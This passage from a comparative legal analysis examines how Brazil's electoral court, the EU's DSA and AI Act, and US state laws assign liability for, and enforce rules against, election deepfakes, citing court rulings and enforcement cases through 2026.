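The STF refined its ruling on 17 June 2026. WILMAP's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database on platform liability, reports that the court expressly ruled out strict liability (liability without fault). A platform that receives a notice can now defend itself by showing that, after a diligent review, there was reasonable doubt about whether the content was illegal. According to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*, the court also made platforms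 jointly liable with the author after a notice, but set no deadlines for removal. Article 9-E imposes joint liability but doesn't include the reasonable-doubt defence, which a platform would plead over a convincing voice clone.

### What changed in March 2026

By then the TSE had extended article 9-E. The item on AI now covers any synthetic content that breaks the resolution's bans or its labelling rules, so it includes labelled deepfakes, which the 2024 wording had missed. The TSE also added an item on political violence against women. Platforms must also give candidates and parties a dedicated tool for reporting violations.

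The most useful addition for the mayor is that once an electoral court has ordered a recording down, a platform that knows of the decision must remove identical or substantially equivalent posts without waiting for another order. The judge can also alert other platforms so that they act before the clip spreads there. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that a national court may order a platform to remove identical or equivalent posts without imposing general monitoring.

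Only the new item on copies states that no further court order is needed. Artigo 19 pointed out that a lawyer for the network could therefore argue that the other items, including the one on unlabelled AI content, require an order.

The rules for paid posts are even more confusing. Article 28(4) of the campaign rules makes platforms liable for paid content only if they disobey a court order. In March the TSE added four exceptions: false claims that discredit the voting system, incitement of crimes against the democratic state, content that promotes the overthrow of the constitutional order, and political violence against women. Deepfakes aren't among them. Read literally, the rules might require a network to remove the fake recording at once if it spread for free, but let it wait for a court order if someone had paid to promote it. The STF's general rule, by contrast, treats platforms more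 strictly when they take money.

Pontalti and colleagues resolve the conflict by giving article 9-E priority in cases of grave risk, because it is the more specific and the later rule, and leaving ordinary paid advertising under article 28(4). This worked for the 2024 text they analyse. Since March, however, the argument from timing has favoured article 28(4), because its list of exceptions is newer than the original article 9-E. A judge could still prefer article 9-E, because the TSE amended the AI item in the same resolution, but Artigo 19 is right that the court should say plainly which rule prevails.

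### A duty to succeed or a duty to try

Pontalti and colleagues place article 9-E between the DSA, which requires proportionate and auditable diligence, and India's IT Rules, which set short, fixed deadlines. The version of the Indian rules they used gives platforms 36 hours to remove illegal content after an order or notice, but India cut this to three hours in February 2026.

Their account of the DSA needs correcting in places. The comparison table attributes the duty to remove known illegal content to article 22, but the relevant provision is article 6. Article 22 deals with "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. The table also presents active diligence as the basis of liability under the DSA, and likens it to the basis of article 9-E. But article 6 only sets out when a platform can't be liable, and other laws determine when it is. The DSA does impose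 duties of diligence, but a platform that neglects them doesn't automatically become jointly liable for what its users post.

The IDP chapter also describes article 9-E inconsistently. It first calls the article a "duty of result", which a platform breaches whenever the content stays up, however hard it tried to comply. A few pages later, it says that joint liability carries no automatic presumption of fault and that a platform is liable for failing to act diligently against manifest risks. In the mayor's case, a network that reviewed the clip carefully but wrongly judged it genuine would lose under the first description and could win under the second.

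The wording of Article 9-E favours strict liability, because it makes platforms liable for failing to remove content immediately and mentions neither knowledge nor diligence. Requiring fault would be better policy and would fit the STF's rejection of strict liability, but a judge would have to add that requirement to the text.

The team wants the TSE to replace "immediate" with deadlines. Platforms would have 24 hours to remove incitement to violence, hate speech and attacks on democratic institutions, 72 hours for deepfakes and complex disinformation, and five days for cases that require checks on whether journalistic material is authentic. Companies would at least know how quickly they must act. But 72 hours is far too long for the mayor, because a network could leave the recording up until polling day and still comply. The proposal would also let users contest a removal only after the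 election period, which is too late for someone who posted a genuine recording that voters ought to hear.

### The AI developer

Conceição complained that the TSE overlooked AI developers, which was true of the 2024 text. Article 9-E penalises services that fail to take content down, but a company that sells a voice-cloning tool usually doesn't host the recordings people make with it.

The March 2026 rules on chatbots partly address his point. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), an order on the compliance plans that platforms must prepare, lists generative AI among the services these plans may cover. Neither the rules nor the order specifically forbids cloning a candidate's voice. The mayor would have to rely on the broad ban on favouring or disfavouring anyone politically, and argue that the tool itself did so by producing the audio, although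 the more natural reading is that the user did. The chatbot rules also set no penalty of their own for AI companies.

The AI Act is clearer. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates synthetic audio to mark its output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The requirement applies even if the person using the tool is a private individual with no duty to disclose anything, and it covers free and open-source systems. A mark could help the network recognise the mayor's recording as a fake, if nobody had removed the mark and the network checked for it.

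But a provider that marks its output properly complies with article 50(2), whatever the user does with the clip. If it doesn't, a regulator can act, but the Act gives the mayor no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

US state election laws generally don't hold AI developers liable, because they punish people who distribute a deepfake to deceive voters. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 comes closer to the European approach by requiring large developers to embed information about the origin of AI-made images, video and audio. Section 230 may protect AI developers less than it protects social networks, since a cloning tool helps create the recording, but the courts have not settled how far the law covers generative AI.

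## Who enforces the rules, and what enforcement has shown

In Brazil, electoral judges decide whether a particular post is lawful, and they can have it taken down within hours. EU regulators examine how a platform works as a whole, which has so far taken them years. In the United States, candidates and prosecutors have to go to court to enforce the deepfake laws, and they have rarely done so.

### Who acts, and what they can do

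In Brazil, candidates, parties and electoral prosecutors can complain about a clip to an electoral judge. The losing side can appeal to the regional court and then to the TSE. The fastest procedure comes from the TSE's resolution of October 2022, which the Supreme Federal Court upheld in December 2023. Leite and Azeredo (2025) explain in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024* that it gives platforms two hours to remove false claims about the electoral process, including voting and counting. For a smear against one candidate, the judge sets the deadline, normally at least 24 hours but less in exceptional circumstances. The penalty for breaking the deepfake ban is loss of candidacy or office, and general electoral law adds eight years of ineligibility for serious abuse.

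In the EU, the Commission supervises the very large platforms under the DSA, and a regulator in each member state supervises most of the others. Both can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities enforce the transparency duties in article 50 of the AI Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These regulators don't decide whether a particular clip about a candidate should stay online. A candidate who wants such a ruling has to use national law, and some countries have a fast procedure for this. A 2018 French law, for example, requires a judge to rule within 48 hours on requests to stop the deliberate mass spread of false claims online in the three months before a national election.

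US states rely on injunctions, civil suits and some criminal penalties. Minnesota comes closest to Brazil, because a candidate convicted under its deepfake law also forfeits the nomination or office. A Brazilian electoral court, however, can unseat a candidate without a criminal trial.

| | Brazil | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main enforcers | Electoral judges | The Commission and national regulators | Prosecutors, and candidates who sue |
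| What they examine | A post, or a campaign's conduct | A platform's systems, or a company's labelling | A post, and the intent behind it |
| Speed | Hours or days for removal, sometimes years for a final ruling | Years | Potentially days for an injunction, much longer for a trial |
| Heaviest penalty for a candidate | Loss of candidacy or office | A fine under the AI Act, if the campaign made the deepfake | Varies; loss of office in Minnesota |
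| Heaviest penalty for a platform | Hourly fines and suspension | 6% of worldwide turnover | Usually none, because of Section 230 |

### Single posts and whole systems

A judge can rule quickly because the question is narrow, namely whether a particular clip involving a particular candidate broke a particular rule. The order may arrive before most voters have seen the clip, but it doesn't change the recommendation system that spread it. The whole process can still be slow. The TSE upheld Evandro Leitão's fine for his fake celebrity endorsements in May 2026, more than 18 months after he had won the election in Fortaleza.

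The DSA covers platforms' recommendation systems. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including harm to electoral processes, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they identify, for instance by changing how they recommend content or marking deepfakes. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks each platform's compliance every year at the platform's expense, and the platform must later publish the results. Article 36 lets the Commission demand emergency measures only in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, so an ordinary wave of election lies would not qualify.

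Article 9-D of the Brazilian rules imposes some similar duties. Platforms must adopt suitable terms of use, open channels for complaints, plan preventive and corrective action, publish their results and, in election years, assess how their services affect the integrity of the vote. The assessment must also consider political violence against women.

The Brazilian text has no equivalent of the EU's independent auditors, and it doesn't distinguish a global network from a small forum. Pontalti and colleagues propose giving the heaviest duties, including yearly independent audits, to platforms with many active users in Brazil. The 2024 text also sets no deadline within the election year for the impact assessment, so a platform could finish it too late to change anything before the vote.

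Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024), in *Construindo Consensos*, saw strong signs that the TSE lacked the sanctions and procedures to make platforms comply with article 9-D. They argued that monitoring companies on that scale takes skills and resources that an electoral court has never needed for its traditional work. In July 2026 the TSE began to require compliance plans, which it can check, but a plan that a company writes about itself is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

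### How regional courts applied the ban in 2024

Caballero and colleagues also made the first systematic study of the case law. They searched the TSE's database and Jusbrasil, a private legal archive, for regional rulings that used the word "deepfake" after the 2024 resolution took effect. By 19 September 2024 they had found 57, one under seal.

The courts disagreed on what the ban covered. In São Paulo, the mayoral hopeful Tabata Amaral posted a video that put the face of the mayor, Ricardo Nunes, on the body of Ken from the film *Barbie*. The regional court unanimously cleared her, partly because no voter could think the video was real. The court in Rio Grande do Sul likewise held that a crude montage of two candidates as clowns was not a deepfake.

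The court in Minas Gerais took the opposite view. A candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia had posted a video of his late grandfather, a four-time mayor, embracing him. The court ordered the video removed even though it carried an AI label, holding that the ban was total, whether or not a clip misled anyone. The TSE's September 2026 ruling on realism has since settled much of this dispute in favour of the narrower reading of the ban.

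Judges also disagreed about private messaging. In 21 rulings they considered whether a clip had spread or could spread widely, though the deepfake ban sets no such condition. The court in Goiás thought a WhatsApp group of 108 people too small to matter in a city with more than 150,000 voters, while in Pernambuco groups with 308 members in total were enough. Requiring wide spread arguably leaves much of Brazil's political rumour out of the courts' reach, since a forger can use many small groups, but courts could hardly police those groups without intruding on private conversations. EU law draws a similar line. When the Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large platform in January 2026, it included only the public Channels feature and left private chats out.

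In 51 of the 57 cases, the material had appeared before the official campaign began on 16 August, and only two cases concerned the campaign itself, so the study barely covers the weeks when deepfakes would matter most. Some rulings only mention the word "deepfake", including one from Ceará that was about slogans and hashtags. Kira and colleagues rely on this study when they describe the courts' conflicting readings, so their account doesn't confirm it independently.

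Leite and Azeredo searched for "artificial intelligence" in the regional electoral courts' collegiate rulings from March to December 2024, got 310 results and discussed a selection. In Maranhão, the court tolerated a fake newsflash in which the cloned voice of a famous television presenter announced that the councillors of Icatu, missing for three years, had been found. The same court punished a video in which a candidate's allies seemed to confess to belonging to a gang. It accepted that a lawyer might find the editing crude, but said the video was aimed at a town of 45,000 voters with every level of schooling.

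The two researchers conclude that the resolution gave judges the legal means they needed to take down harmful AI content. Their examples support that but were hand-picked, so they can't show how often or how quickly judges acted. They do show how broadly the rules apply. In Pranchita, Paraná, the court found that a party had broken the rules by adding its logo and its candidates' pictures to real photographs of an Independence Day parade, which made the people there look like supporters.

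### What the courts did not see

Rulings cover only clips that somebody complained about. Santano's *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* describes a direct search for AI clips. Election observers followed 975 TikTok accounts between 4 September and 28 October 2024, searched the platform for terms such as "deepfake" and checked the results with a detection tool. They found 20 suspected AI videos. Most were jokes or satire, and none had a wide impact.

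Santano takes this as a sign that the TSE's rules worked at first, but the data can't separate the effect of the rules from a lack of interest in deepfakes among campaigns. Searching for the word "deepfake" also finds openly artificial videos more easily than forgeries that pass as real. The observers could not monitor WhatsApp at all, and they had to leave out Facebook and Instagram, partly because Meta, which owns both, closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in August 2024.

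Sexual deepfakes are the clearest gap. Caballero and colleagues found no rulings on them, although the press had reported at least three cases under investigation, including one in which Amaral was the victim. They suggest that victims struggle to prove who made or spread the images, as the courts require. In a case about a non-sexual deepfake, the court in Paraná rejected screenshots from a WhatsApp group as too weak to identify the author.

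There is even less evidence that the platforms' own duties were enforced. When Kira and colleagues emailed the TSE on 5 May 2025, it replied that it had found no precedents applying article 9-D or article 9-E. They attribute this to caution by judges who knew that article 9-E was legally doubtful. Another, simpler reason may be that a candidate can get an ordinary order to remove a clip without arguing about the platform's liability.

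Outside court, Meta and Google signed agreements with the TSE in 2024. Meta displayed official election information to its users, and the agreements provided for training and for reporting channels connected to the court's disinformation alert system. Kira and colleagues say article 9-D influenced these measures. It may have, but Pontalti and colleagues document that the TSE already had cooperation agreements with platforms in 2020 and 2022, before the article existed.

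### Who has to prove that a clip is fake

Two of the 2024 cases show why, in March 2026, the TSE let judges shift the burden of proof to the publisher. In Ipojuca, Pernambuco, two people appealed against a fine of R$20,000 for sharing videos that accused the mayor and a councillor of crimes. They argued that no expert had examined the material. The regional court replied that anyone could hear the fake voice, and that sharing the videos was enough, whoever had made them. In Minas Gerais, a judge had barred a council candidate from elections for eight years and fined her R$50,000 over an allegedly manipulated video. The regional court annulled the judgment because, without an expert report, it couldn't tell whether AI had altered the sound.

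Under that rule, the candidate in the Minas Gerais case might have had to show that the recording was genuine. The rule saves time, which matters when an expert report could arrive after the vote.

Reversing the burden of proof hurts people who post real material. Leite and Azeredo also worry that platforms will delete genuine videos reported as fakes, and they would give the person who posted the video 12 or 24 hours to respond. With the burden reversed, a response may not be enough, because someone who found an old clip online rarely has the original file. Judges must give reasons for shifting the burden, which offers some protection. But they may shift it when the technical evidence is unclear, which is when they are most likely to be wrong.

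### The election of October 2026

The TSE prepared for the general election with further agreements and advice. Coutinho (2026) reported in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* that Judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques defended preventive measures against deepfakes in June. In July, the TSE announced new partnerships with platforms, and its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, called for a clear division of responsibilities between the court and the companies (TSE, 2026). On 3 August, he signed an agreement on good practice in AI with the Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in court (TSE, 2026). Peixoto (2026), in *Eleições 2026*, called the preparations the judiciary's contingency plan against AI.

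By 1 September more than 50 cases depended on how the TSE would interpret the deepfake ban, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Some involved fake endorsements and invented opinion polls. This count of open disputes isn't comparable with the 57 rulings of 2024, which were decisions in municipal races.

Neither of the two best-known disputes, over the football video and the Bolsonaro avatar, led to a penalty for a candidate before the vote. All of this evidence predates the first round on 4 October, so it can't show how many clips were removed during the final month or whether anyone lost a candidacy. No study of this election like those of 2024 is known yet.

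### Missing supervisor, missing data, small fines

Kira and colleagues argue that Brazil has no specialised body to supervise platforms, and that the TSE's main authority is over parties and candidates. In August 2026 the TSE (2026) set up a council on disinformation and AI with experts from ten fields. The council advises the court's president, so it addresses the criticism about expertise but not the one about supervision. The present arrangement could also be defended because a government may find judges harder to pressure than a new agency. Its drawback is that one court writes the rules, monitors compliance and hears disputes.

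They also complain that the TSE publishes too little about enforcement. In August 2024, Caballero and colleagues found that the AI section of the court's public repository of disinformation rulings was empty. In July 2026 the TSE (2026) presented the repository as a tool for greater transparency. It helps lawyers find precedents, but a collection of rulings doesn't show how many removal orders judges issued, how long platforms took to comply or how many orders a higher court reversed. The DSA, by contrast, requires most platforms to send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database.

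Low fines are the third weak point. Leitão's R$15,000 fine is a small expense for a mayoral campaign in a city of more than two million people. For platforms, the top rate of R$150,000 an hour comes to R$3.6 million a day, or roughly €600,000. A platform would have to defy an order for about 200 days to owe the €120 million that the Commission fined X in December 2025.

Brazilian judges can also make a stronger threat, which is to suspend a platform. On 30 August 2024 Moraes, acting as a Supreme Federal Court justice, suspended X nationwide for defying court orders and having no legal representative in Brazil. The block lasted until 8 October, two days after the first round of the municipal elections. X paid R$28.6 million in fines and complied. The suspension also deprived millions of law-abiding users of a place to discuss the election, which is a good reason to prefer larger fines.

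### The European record

The Commission published its election guidelines in March 2024, before the European Parliament vote in June. They advise very large platforms to set up election teams with local knowledge, label AI-made content, limit the spread of disinformation through their recommendation systems and review their performance after each election. The guidelines aren't binding, but a platform that doesn't follow them must be able to show that its own measures are equally effective.

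Romania's 2024 presidential election was the hardest test of enforcement. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in polls, won the first round after a surge on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December. Eleven days later, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its recommendation system and its handling of political advertising. Romania reran the election in May 2025. A year after opening the case, the Commission had still not decided whether TikTok had broken the law.

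The Commission took almost two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine X in the first decision of its kind under the DSA. The decision concerned misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. The archive and research access matter to elections because outsiders need them to detect covert campaigns, but the decision didn't find that X had mishandled an election. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive. In January 2026, the Commission opened a deepfake investigation into X over its AI system Grok, mainly because of sexualised images.

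Critics of the EU's slowness are right that a decision two years after a vote can't protect that vote. The Commission's defenders can answer that a fine worth billions requires solid evidence and a fair hearing, and that an open case can change a company's behaviour long before it ends. The one good example is Meta's response to the proceedings the Commission opened in April 2024, partly because Meta was about to close CrowdTangle. Within weeks, Meta launched public dashboards for monitoring the European election in all 27 member states, though it shut them down afterwards. Meta made no such concession to Brazilian researchers, who lost CrowdTangle less than two months before their own election.

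The AI Act has hardly any record to judge. Its original timetable applied article 50 only from August 2026.

### The American record

In the best-known US case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and the company that carried them paid $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

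None of these actions relied on a law against election deepfakes. The federal fine was for disguising the number the calls came from, and the state used older election offences. Prosecutions under the deepfake statutes are hard to find. Most litigation has been about whether the laws are valid, as in California and Minnesota.
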